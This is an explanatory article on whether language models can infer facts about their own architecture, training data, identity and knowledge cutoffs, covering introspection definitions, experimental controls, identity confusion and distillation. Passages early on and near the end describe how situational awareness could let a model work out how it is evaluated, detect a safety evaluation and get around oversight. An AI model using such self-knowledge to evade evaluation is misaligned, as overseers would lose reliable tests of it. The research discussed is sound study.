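# Can language models infer facts about their own architecture and training?

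## What a language model might know about itself, and how to test it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and users often ask them how many parameters they have, when their training data ends, or whether they would change an answer if the user pushed back. A model's answer to a question about itself is a *self-report*. Many self-reports are wrong. Correct ones are harder to interpret, because a model can get the answer right by repeating a document or guessing what is true of most models, without inferring anything about itself in particular.

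Developers would like models to report reliably on themselves, since asking a model about its beliefs and goals is much easier than analyzing its internals. But *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) warns that this ability could also add to a model's *situational awareness*, meaning its knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. A model with enough situational awareness might work out how its developers evaluate it and get around their oversight.

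### Weights, activations and text

A model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers (an embedding) and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer transforms the numbers using *weights*, or parameters, which are stored values that training adjusts. The layers' outputs are called *activations* and, unlike the weights, they change with each new text. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A *sampling* procedure picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The *temperature* setting controls how random the picks are. Near zero, the procedure almost always picks the most likely token, and at high values it picks unlikely ones much more often.

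Training comes in stages. During *pretraining*, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make each next token in a very large body of text more probable. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, which developers use to turn a general text predictor into an assistant with a name and a manner. Some researchers train only a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights fixed.

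A trained model's weights don't change while it talks to someone. Unless an experimenter alters its activations directly, everything it says about itself must come from those weights and the text it is given. That text often begins with a *system prompt*, which contains instructions that the company running the model places before the user's words.

### Six kinds of fact

Some of the facts a model might report about itself concern its training and architecture. Those about training include the contents, size and cutoff date of its data, whether human ratings shaped its answers, and whether it learned from another model's outputs. Those about architecture include the number of layers and parameters, and whether the model is a *mixture of experts*, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks in a layer.

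Other facts concern the model in use. Some are about its running conditions, which include the temperature, the system prompt and any *quantization*, which means storing the weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Some are about its behavior, such as what it would answer to a given prompt or how often it would give in to a user who objects. Others are about its internal state, such as what its activations represent while it processes a particular sentence.

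Outsiders can learn some of these facts far more easily than others, and a model's architecture is often public. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B as a dense model, meaning every parameter works on every token, with 27 billion parameters in 64 layers. It lists Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one token, in 40 layers. A later model trained on that table can reproduce it. The two Qwen models finished training before the table existed, so they would need to get the figures from somewhere else, such as their developer's fine-tuning data or a prompt that includes them.

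Temperature is a very different case. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, observe that whoever runs the model sets the temperature at the time of the conversation, so no training document can contain the current value. A model that reports it correctly more often than chance must be picking up some trace of it.

### Four routes to a correct answer

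The simplest way for a language model to get a fact about itself is from text that states it, in the training data or the prompt. Binder and colleagues give the example "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI". This is true when GPT-4o produces it, but it probably shows no self-examination, because the fine-tuning data or system prompt likely includes it. False self-reports can come from the same sources. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. The researchers attributed this answer to mimicry of the many accounts that human writers have given of their own work.

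A model can also infer facts about itself from evidence available to anyone. In the same study, an earlier Gemini model running at low temperature concluded that its temperature was probably low because its recent responses had been consistent and unadventurous. Any reader of those responses could have concluded the same. A model can also draw on general knowledge of AI systems. If it predicts that it would rarely insult a user, it will usually be right, but so would anyone who has used a few chatbots and made the same prediction. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) describes what models have in such cases as a theory of how AI assistants behave, rather than a model of themselves.

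A third route is fine-tuning, which can store a self-description in the weights. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a model that accurately calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to say so, not because it inspected its own architecture. (The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models.) A model with a different design would presumably say the same thing after the same training, and the statement would be false.

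Models can also learn to describe themselves without being trained to do so. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used LoRA adapters to teach a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose products for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had hidden numerical preferences over five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine, and the training examples contained only choices. Early in training, the model's choices followed the hidden preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the preferences it stated when asked correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). Later, the first correlation rose to 0.92 and the second to 0.83.

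Atkinson and colleagues separate two properties. A report is *faithful* if it matches the behavior, and *grounded* if the process it describes also produces the report. To look for grounding, they scored how much each part of an adapter contributed to the model's choices and to its reports. The two sets of scores were far more similar in faithful models than in unfaithful ones (average similarity 0.34 against 0.08), which suggests that the faithful models' reports drew on the same stored preferences as their choices. So a description that emerges from fine-tuning can be grounded, and this route is not sharply distinct from the next one.

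The next route is the model's own internal states. The usual comparison is with hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behavior, while other people have to go by your face or your words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to explain *privileged access*, which for a language model means the ability to learn something about itself that an outsider with the same text and comparable computation could not learn as well. Lindsey's method of *concept injection* tests this route. The experimenter adds a vector that represents a concept to the model's activations, then asks whether the model notices anything, with no clue to the injection in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the wider field, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal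 nor reliable.

The wording of a model's answer rarely shows how the model reached it. Another of Binder and colleagues' examples is the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the model received a great deal of negative feedback on multiplication during training, another model given the same feedback could reach the same conclusion. If it received none, the statement might reflect something internal. Because the wording is the same in both cases, the experiments rely heavily on comparisons with outside observers.

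### Three definitions of introspection

Researchers usually call the use of the internal route introspection, but they disagree about what qualifies. Under Binder and colleagues' definition, a model M1 accesses a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly when asked, and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. M2 can use the training data in any way, such as by fine-tuning on it or reading it in the prompt. The definition rules out the training data and whatever follows from it as M1's source, but otherwise leaves open how M1 arrives at the fact.

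This also rules out *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts that appeared in its training data but not in the prompt. Such conclusions follow from the training data, so M2 could in principle reach them too. No one has run the test exactly as defined. Binder and colleagues gave M2 many examples of M1's behavior instead of M1's full training data, and assumed that the two were roughly equivalent for their tasks.

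In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue against a "lightweight" definition of introspection proposed by Comșa and Shanahan. Under that definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. The definition has a respectable precedent in the view of some philosophers that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by applying the same theory of mind to themselves. By Comșa and Shanahan's definition, a model that correctly infers its temperature from its own output is introspecting, because the temperature shaped the output and the output shaped the report.

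Song and colleagues reply with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer reading and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly, and a causal chain runs from the fever to the answer, yet nobody would call this introspection. Song and colleagues propose that a process in an AI counts as introspection if it gives information about the AI's internal states more reliably than any third party could with the same amount of computation or less, assuming that the third party has no special knowledge of the situation. The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. Faster hardware makes no difference, because the comparison concerns the amount of computation and not its price.

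Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept the need for privileged access and add a condition they call second-order computation: the report must come from a representation that is *about* another of the model's representations. They argue that a language model does everything with its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive is reading out an internal state, but nobody considers that introspection on its sentiment. They compare second-order computation to reflection in programming languages, which lets a program obtain and act on descriptions of the values in its memory, as well as use the values themselves.

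Three cases show how the definitions differ. The first is a model that judges its temperature from its own text. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection. Song and colleagues do not, citing an experiment in which models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. Singh and colleagues would not count it either. Binder and colleagues' definition leaves the case unclear because it does not specify whether M2 can also read M1's output, and Lindsey considers the definition too weak for this reason.

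A model might predict a property of its answer to a question by silently working out the answer and reading the property off. Binder and colleagues call this self-simulation and regard it as a plausible mechanism for introspection. For Singh and colleagues it satisfies only privileged access, since the model extracts the property from an ordinary computation. The definition based on the amount of computation, read strictly, excludes every self-prediction of this kind, because a third party who can run the model can ask it the question and look at the answer. For a short answer, this takes no more computation than asking the model to predict it. But Song and colleagues describe Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged self-access, so they seem to have a more restricted third party in mind, even though they let the third party prompt the model in the temperature case. Whether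 self-simulation counts as introspection under this definition therefore depends largely on what the third party may do, which the definition leaves rather open.

The last case is a hypothetical from Singh and colleagues. Suppose a model produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation vector passes some threshold. The model would detect tampering quite reliably, and an outsider with only the text could not match it, which is enough for privileged access. Singh and colleagues still don't call this introspection, because a threshold alarm need not represent the activation *as* an activation, just as the metal strip in a thermostat responds to temperature without having thoughts about it.

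Their second condition captures part of what many people mean by "introspection", but they acknowledge that they offer no direct test for it, and philosophers have not agreed on what makes one state a representation of another. Lindsey also requires a "metacognitive representation" but reports only indirect evidence of one. Privileged access is the more useful standard for most facts about data, architecture and behavior, because an experiment can test for it by giving an outsider the same chance to infer them. Lindsey would reserve "introspection" for access to internal states and use "self-modeling" or "self-knowledge" for facts about how a model would behave.

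### Controls

Every control in this field tests how well some outsider could predict the model's behavior. The simplest outsider knows only which answer is most common. Suppose a model continues number sequences and 80% of its continuations are even. Someone who always guesses "even" will be right 80% of the time without looking at the sequences. Binder and colleagues count any self-prediction as a failure unless it beats this *most-common-answer baseline*.

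Blandfort and Pawar guard against the same problem by scoring predictions with a correlation. They measure how often a model shows some behavior under many different conditions, ask the model to predict each rate, and correlate the predictions with the measured rates across conditions, so a constant guess scores zero. For example, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer under pushback 0% of the time in every school subject, but its actual rate varied by subject. They also estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the measurement error in the rates. If the ceiling is low, a low score is only weak evidence that the model predicts its behavior poorly.

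In *self-prediction*, a model (M1) forecasts its own behavior, and in *cross-prediction*, a different, more capable model (M2) forecasts M1's behavior. Binder and colleagues fine-tune both models on the same number of examples of M1's answers, then compare their forecasts on new tasks. They also swap the models' roles. If Llama 70B and GPT-4o each predict their own behavior better than the other does, superior general ability cannot explain both results. They found this self-advantage on simple tasks.

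A simpler variant needs no fine-tuning and only changes whom the question is about. Blandfort and Pawar did this with nine behavioral evaluations and twelve model configurations from six companies. When models saw the exact test items and predicted their own rates, the average correlation with their measured behavior was 0.24. When they answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The other models' answers about *themselves* predicted the target model's behavior better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A separate analyst model that read a record of the target's past behavior reached 0.28, while targets that read their own record reached 0.19. Without these comparisons, a reader might well have taken the 0.24 correlation as evidence of modest self-knowledge.

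Blandfort and Pawar also check whether each model has anything distinctive to know about itself. On a test of general capability, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. On tests of agents following company policies, about 97% was. A model's failure to beat other models is therefore much stronger evidence against self-knowledge on the policy tests than on the general capability test, where it is weak evidence.

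An *input-only baseline* gives the outsider only the prompt. It is most useful when experimenters ask a model to report something they have measured in its activations. In one such design, they compute a label for each sentence from the model's activations, show the model some labeled sentences, and ask it to label a new one. The labels may follow the meaning of the sentences, in which case any competent reader could learn the pattern, and the model could succeed without reading its own activations.

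Singh and colleagues test whether a task requires privileged access to a model's internal states. They use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. They train the probe on the embeddings at "layer 0", before any layer has processed the text. If it predicts the labels as well as the model does, as it did in their re-analyses, the task does not require access to deeper states. They also shuffle the original labels, fit a direction in the activations to the shuffled labels, and use that direction to define new ones. The new labels still describe something real in the activations, but the model can no longer infer them from the meaning of the sentences. These controls can show that a model doesn't need privileged access to succeed, but they can't rule out that it has such access, since a model may have two ways of solving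 a task.

Researchers can also remove the cue from the experiment. Aoki and colleagues require the model to write the same sentence on every turn while it tries to raise a score that they compute from its activations. Because the text is fixed and the model gets no explanation of the score, a reader of the conversation cannot tell which internal feature the score measures. They found only small and inconsistent signs that the model could control the score.

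However, giving an outside observer more tools does not always improve its predictions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked an outside AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behavior. The agent did no better with any of three tools for reading the model's activations than with the transcript alone. Text alone is a strong baseline, and an experiment that omits it can make access to a model's internals look more useful than it is.

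### Why a near-identical model makes the best rival

Cross-prediction has a weakness that more training data for the rival model cannot fix. If models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, a model will predict itself best even without special access to its own states, because no other model resembles it as closely. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behavior help predict that behavior better than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones, and treats this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The result is useful to anyone who wants good explanations, but it is incomplete evidence of privileged access, because a rival from another family differs from the model in training data, architecture and habits all at once.

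Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, built their test around this problem. They took pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, that differ only in one grammatical feature, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

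For the other measure, ΔMeta, they asked the model about the sentences, for instance which of the two is better English, and compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. They then correlated model A's ΔMeta with model B's ΔDirect for every pairing of 21 open models, including each model with itself. The pairs ranged from unrelated models to models that differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They measured how similar two models were by the correlation between their ΔDirect scores.

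If models can introspect on their grammar, model A's answers should match A's own probabilities better than the similarity between models alone would predict. They did not. More similar models predicted each other better, and after accounting for similarity, a model had no added advantage in predicting itself. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. However, correlations in the grammar experiment were small, never above 0.25 even within a single model, so any such advantage would have been hard to detect. The researchers leave open that larger commercial models might do better.

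**The numbers in this example are invented.** Model A continues 1,000 number sequences, and 550 of its answers are even. In separate conversations, after fine-tuning on other sequences, A predicts whether its answer to each would be odd or even, without first writing the answer. Two other models train on the same record of A's answers and also predict whether A's answers would be odd or even. One is D, a distant model from another company. The other is B, a sibling with the same architecture and training data as A but different initial random weights. When B continues the 1,000 sequences itself, all but 100 of its answers match A's in being odd or even.

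| Predictor of A's answers (invented figures) | Correct out of 1,000 | Correct on the 100 where A and B disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Always "even" | 550 | 52 |
| Distant model D | 600 | 51 |
| Sibling B | 710 | 48 |
| Model A itself | 720 | 50 |

A's lead of 170 over the constant guess shows that its predictions respond to the individual sequences. This does not establish self-knowledge, because D also beats the constant guess, by 50, using only the public record. A standard cross-prediction study would report A's lead of 120 over D as a self-advantage. That lead shows that A has something useful for the task that D lacks.

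A's lead over D probably comes from something A shares with its sibling, B, such as similar habits with number sequences. B has no access to A's activations but still gets 110 more answers right than D, so B's lead must come from something it has in common with A. That can also account for nearly all of A's lead, since B trails A by only 10, and chance alone produces gaps of around 20 in a test of this size if the two models' errors are independent.

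B might predict A by working out its *own* answer, which would serve almost as well as access to A because the two models agree on 900 of the 1,000 sequences. A near-tie in the total therefore doesn't rule out that each model is simulating itself. The right-hand column addresses this by covering only the 100 sequences on which they disagree. If A could work out its own answers accurately, it might get 90 of these right, while B, working out its own answers equally well, would get about 10. A's lead over B in the full set would then be nearer 80 than 10, assuming the other 900 predictions stayed the same. In the invented data, both models get about half of the disagreements right, which is no better than chance, and nothing suggests that A is consulting its own computation.

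Real experiments seldom include another model this similar to the one being tested, or enough disagreements between the two to fill that column. The grammar study by Song and colleagues partly addressed this by keeping only the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models differed from the rest.

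## Self-descriptions learned from documents

A model's developer chooses its name, so the model can only learn it from text. If the model gives a wrong name, the error is a clue to what that text contained.

The text a model draws on to describe itself comes from three places. Pretraining data describes many AI systems, but mostly earlier ones, since people write about a model after its release. *Post-training*, which covers fine-tuning and any other training after pretraining, can add example conversations in which the assistant gives a particular name and maker. The system prompt can supply facts the model didn't learn in training, such as its exact version.

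Models identify their family far more reliably than their version. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 320 trials with four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models named the right family, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 trials and never gave their exact model name. In December 2026, Variengien (*LLMs don't know who they are*, 2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, with no system prompt, which model they thought they were. They too identified their family but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, in Claude's case) or version number. Ordinary chat products state both in the system prompt.

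An outsider can identify a model considerably better than the model can identify itself. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a way to do this from one-word answers to questions such as "Name a color". Most models give the same answers, but each differs from the consensus in consistent ways. With forty answers, the method identifies the correct model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. It requires a record of every candidate's earlier answers. A model has no such record that includes itself, so it can't use this method on itself.

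Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Cognition in Large Language Models*, questioned 48 models and reported that most were aware of their own architecture. But the opening prompt already included an explanation of how language models work and the researchers' conjectures about their "deep architecture". A model could pass by repeating the prompt or by describing transformers in general, which would be correct for nearly all the models tested.

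### How often models give the wrong name

Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge that OpenAI had developed it, and referred a user who wanted technical details to OpenAI's site. Some people suspected that Spark was a relabeled ChatGPT, but iFlytek denied this and blamed overlapping training data. The case helped motivate the first systematic study of what Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, call *identity confusion*. They used a language model to reword 77 questions, such as "Who are you?" and "Who is your creator?", and to sort the answers. Models from English-speaking countries also got questions in Chinese, and Chinese models got questions in English.

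Seven of the 27 models (26%) showed some confusion. Questioning stopped at a model's first error, so this figure doesn't measure how often the models made mistakes. Spark made none by then, and answered every identity question with the same stock reply, which gave its name and maker.

*Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a 2026 survey on the forum LessWrong, is a better guide to how often models misidentify themselves. It asked 190 models eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, without a system prompt. Some hosting services quietly add their own instructions, which could supply or hide a name, so the survey excluded any host whose token counts were too high for a message as short as "hi". About 60% of the models gave a name other than their official one at least once. Only about 8% of all answers did so, and the rate for the median model was under 1%, though a few models did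 it constantly. In an earlier survey of 102 models, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, the rate was 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and 39% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) uses a harder test with mostly indirect questions. One of its 12 prompts describes a museum exhibit about the model fifty years from now and asks how the sentence "This creation was developed by" would end. Another is about a film detective looking for the organization that made the model. If the model evades the question, an AI agent asks up to three follow-ups, each more direct than the last. A separate judge model grades the conversation. The strict error rate counts only false claims that a model makes directly and in the first person. The lenient rate also counts false claims that are hedged or made within fiction.

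Each of 16 models received every prompt ten times, except that text-only models did not receive the three image prompts. Strict rates ranged from 0% to 82%. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest, followed by Qwen3.5-Plus at 74% and Step-3.5-Flash at 66%. GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B were all near zero. MiniMax-M2.5's lenient rate was 96%.

These rates don't estimate how often users get a wrong name. Two models appear in both STEMMA and the 102-model survey, where most questions were plain, and both did worse in STEMMA (61% against 39% for Kimi K2.5, and 66% against 27% for Step-3.5-Flash). Role-play encourages models to make things up, so some of the difference may have little to do with what a model would normally call itself. The strict rate also depends on separating direct false claims from hedged ones, and Krishna and Jain found the judge inconsistent at this when they checked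 some of its verdicts by hand.

The rates can fall quickly from one version to the next. Kimi's rate fell from 61% to 11% between K2.5 and K2.6, and Qwen's from 74% to 14% between 3.5-Plus and 3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers strengthened the later models' identity training, but could not check.

### Why the wrong name is often a competitor's

Li and colleagues concluded that identity confusion comes from hallucination, in which models make up false statements, rather than from copying. They compared how often the models used different parts of speech. Versions of the same model had similar profiles, while the confused models' profiles clearly differed. This is decent evidence that no company was serving someone else's model under a new name. It is much weaker evidence against training on another model's outputs, because a model could pick up a name that way without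 matching the other model's use of parts of speech. Hallucination also does not explain why the false name is so often a famous one. In STEMMA, most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Models may learn wrong names from their pretraining text. For a while after its release, ChatGPT was nearly the only well-known AI assistant, so a model that had learned to act like an assistant but had no name of its own might call itself ChatGPT. If so, the wrong name should depend on the language, because people writing in Chinese discuss different products, and for at least some models it does. In the 190-model survey, Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, and one Claude model introduced itself in Chinese as Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese.

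The other common explanation is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. If those outputs include "I'm Claude", the new model may learn to say the same. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Three Kimi models in the 190-model survey fit this explanation well, since 95–100% of their wrong names were Claude. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but used more than a dozen different ones, which suggests instead that it never learned a name. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that the newer Kimi K3 also called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs with an empty system prompt, while GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got its own name right in all ten.

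When a model calls itself by another model's name, that is weak evidence that it was distilled from that model. People post their conversations with Claude and ChatGPT online, and a developer can train on those pages without ever querying either model. Claude models have also called themselves DeepSeek, and few people would conclude from this that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's cloud than through Anthropic's own service, although both offer it as the same model. Krishna and Jain describe their evidence on distillation as only correlational.

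### Tracing a self-description through training

Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders can rarely check these explanations. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, used two model families whose developers published much more. Pythia was trained on text collected before chatbot transcripts became common. OLMo 2's developers released the model at successive stages of training, along with its post-training data. The models are small (at most 1.4 billion parameters), and the study covers statements about being an AI and having an inner life, not about the model's name or maker. Within those limits, it is the most direct evidence available of where self-descriptions come from.

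Šekrst first counted phrases in training data. "As an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's 383 billion tokens of pretraining text, and it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text. The rate is about 2,664 per billion in the sample conversations used for OLMo 2's *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate such samples. It is 4,907 per billion in the data for the next stage, *preference optimization*, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, though this count includes the worse answers.

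Šekrst expected OLMo 2 to adopt chatbot phrases during pretraining, because its data contained some, but the model instead learned to write about chatbots. In 74% of the cases where it called itself an AI, it was continuing a story in which someone questions an AI. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the model called itself an AI in 1.8% of responses. Fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens of sample conversations raised this to 31.1%. Preference optimization cut the rate at which the model said yes to direct questions such as "Do you have feelings?" from 25.2% to 12.4%.

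In all these tests, the post-trained models received their input in a *chat template*, a set of markers, hidden from users, that surround each message and show whose turn it is. Šekrst ran the same questions again as plain text, without the markers.

| Share of OLMo 2 responses | Before post-training, plain text | Finished model, chat template | Finished model, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls itself an AI | 1.8% | 33.8% | 5.2% |
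| Says yes to a direct question about itself | 30.0% | 8.0% | 32.4% |
| Says no to a direct question about itself | 41.2% | 58.8% | 36.0% |
| Says no after the prompt states that it has no inner life | 53.6% | 92.0% | 48.8% |

Without the template, the finished model answers much as it did before post-training, except that it still calls itself an AI about three times as often. Some of the change may be general disruption, since a chat-trained model rarely sees bare text. But the table suggests that post-training ties the self-description to the assistant's turn in a conversation, and that the model describes itself quite differently elsewhere. Even with the template, the description changes easily. When Šekrst asked the finished model for a diary entry "as yourself", it described a human day, with river walks and jogs in the park, in 24 of 25 attempts.

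This suggests how a model might come to give a competitor's name. Post-training teaches it to respond as an assistant, and if the sample conversations don't also teach it a name, it may give the name of the assistant that appears most in its training data. When the chat versions of OLMo give a wrong name in the 190-model survey, it is nearly always ChatGPT. This explanation could account for that result, but so could sample conversations written by ChatGPT. Counting company names in the OLMo data might help decide between the two.

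Šekrst also argues that a self-report is evidence for the state it describes only if that state helped to produce it. A report in learned wording can still meet this condition, because people learn the words for their feelings too. Experiments such as concept injection could support a report if the report changed to match the injected concept. The statement "I am an AI" doesn't need this support, because the developers who put it in the training data knew it was true.

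### Combining facts from separate documents

A model can also give an answer that no single document contains. Chen and colleagues illustrate this out-of-context reasoning with two invented facts: Dr. Nova created the quantum teleporter, and the quantum teleporter allows travel between planets. A model trained on these facts in separate documents could answer "Dr. Nova" when asked who created the device for travel between planets.

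For this to work, the model must have stored both facts in its weights during training, since the prompt contains neither. It must then recall the second fact, which identifies the device as the teleporter, and use that to recall the first, which names the teleporter's creator. If the model answers immediately, it must do this without writing down the middle step.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) tested whether a model would act on a description of the role it was playing. The models were fine-tuned on descriptions of fictitious chatbots. Some documents stated that a company called Latent makes a chatbot named Pangolin, and others that Pangolin answers in German, but none showed Pangolin doing so. The test prompt was a question in English, followed by a label that marked the reply as coming from Latent's AI. To pass, the model had to connect Latent to Pangolin and Pangolin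 to German, then reply in German. Models could do this to some extent, and larger ones did it better, but only when the training data included many rewordings of each fact. These documents stated the chatbot's habit explicitly, whereas in work on behavioral self-awareness a model learns a tendency from examples that never name it.

The label in the prompt gave the fine-tuned model the role of Pangolin. Similarly, a deployed model can apply what it has read about Claude or ChatGPT to itself only if something indicates which of them it is. If it gets the name wrong, it can draw other false conclusions about itself, even from true documents and valid reasoning. For example, a Kimi model that identifies itself as Claude can conclude that Anthropic trained it.

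### Inferring a training method from behavior

In Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the worry is that better logical reasoning will give models more situational awareness, since a model can apply it to facts about itself. Their first example concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The example has two premises and a conclusion:

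1. Systems trained with RLHF show strong preference alignment, meaning that they answer in ways people tend to prefer.
2. I consistently produce preference-aligned outputs.
3. So I was likely trained with RLHF.

Sahoo and colleagues label this *modus ponens*, the rule for concluding "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P". But the inference here concludes "P" from "if P, then Q" and "Q", which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. By the same reasoning, a dog would be a cat because cats have four legs and so does the dog.

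The argument is invalid because RLHF is not the only method that produces such behavior. Supervised fine-tuning on good sample conversations pushes a model in the same direction. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without the second model, also does this, as do methods in which an AI compares the answers using written principles. Distillation from an RLHF-trained model could have the same effect. According to Šekrst, OLMo 2's post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and a final reinforcement stage with automatically checkable rewards, so OLMo 2 would reach the wrong answer if it followed this reasoning.

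The word "likely" allows a more charitable reading, on which the behavior is evidence for RLHF without proving it. How strong that evidence is depends on how much more often the behavior (B) appears with RLHF than without it:

odds of RLHF after seeing B = odds before × P(B | RLHF) / P(B | no RLHF)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model starts out 60% confident that its developers used RLHF, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that 95% of RLHF-trained models show a given behavior, as do 90% of models with some other post-training. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so observing the behavior in itself raises the model's confidence only from 60% to 61%. If the only alternative were no post-training, and just 5% of those models showed the behavior, the ratio would be 19 and the confidence would rise to about 97%. The behavior is therefore good evidence of *some*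 post-training but weak evidence of which kind. Nearly all of the model's confidence in RLHF has to come from its starting estimate, which is based on having read that developers commonly use it.

It isn't obvious how the model would know the second premise either. At the start of a conversation it has none of its own outputs to look at, and the results from Blandfort and Pawar suggest that it may just be relying on what it believes about AI assistants in general. The argument doesn't require privileged access, because anyone who has chatted with the model and read the same papers can make it, and can also look up what the developer has published about the model's training.

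Sahoo and colleagues are right that rules of inference work just as well on premises about oneself. But a better reasoner should also notice when those rules don't apply, and in this chain of inferences it should stop. Their next example has the same problem. A model concludes from increasingly sensitive questions that it is probably in a safety evaluation, but a curious user might ask the same questions.

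Variengien observed a sounder inference. Models that had web access and could run code to test their own abilities barely revised their views of themselves. When they did, it was mostly because they found where their knowledge ends and concluded that they must be a model released after that date. This conclusion follows if the model has the date right, because a developer can't release a model before its training data exists. It rules out older models but doesn't identify which newer model it is, and a user can make the same inference by quizzing the model about recent events.

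## Knowledge cutoffs and training data

Variengien's models inferred how recent they were from when their knowledge ended. To do this well, a model needs to know that date, and there are several it might give.

Developers usually publish a *stated cutoff*, the date at which a model's training data ends. The model's *self-reported cutoff* is the date it gives when asked. Its *claim boundary* is the date up to which it reports knowing particular facts, such as the inflation rate in a given month. Its *effective cutoff* is the date after which its measured knowledge drops. A model can copy the stated cutoff from its prompt or fine-tuning data, so a matching self-reported cutoff is very weak evidence that the model inferred the date. Comparing the claim boundary with the effective cutoff is more informative, because the model must judge its knowledge one fact at a time.

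### What models know and what they claim to know

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares all four dates. It focuses on finance, where analysts test forecasting models on past events. Such a test is worthless if the model already knows what happened. The paper's benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly figures such as inflation and oil prices, the month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions.

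The researchers asked a model about each fact in four separate prompts. The simplest asks only for the value, with four options for a number and three (raised, lowered or unchanged) for a Fed decision. Two more prompts list every option twice, once with a claim to know the answer and once with a claim to be guessing, so a single choice gives both the answer and the claim. One asks the model to recall the value, and the other asks for a prediction. The fourth prompt repeats the prediction question with an assumed date. For example, it adds "Assume that today is May 31, 2023" before a question about inflation in June 2023.

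A model could do well on many of these questions without remembering anything. Picking the option closest to the previous month's figure gives the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues left those facts out when they measured knowledge. The Fed left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers averaged the accuracies for raises, cuts and unchanged months. A model that always picks "unchanged" then scores one third. These controls leave 1,340 facts, on which guessing scores about 27%.

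GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly, but the researchers' breakdown implies that it claimed to know only about 45% of them. Across all 2,226 facts, it claimed to know 38%. When it claimed to know a fact, it was right 95% of the time, and when it said it didn't know, it was still right 61% of the time. In one case, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the correct figure, $55.51, as a guess.

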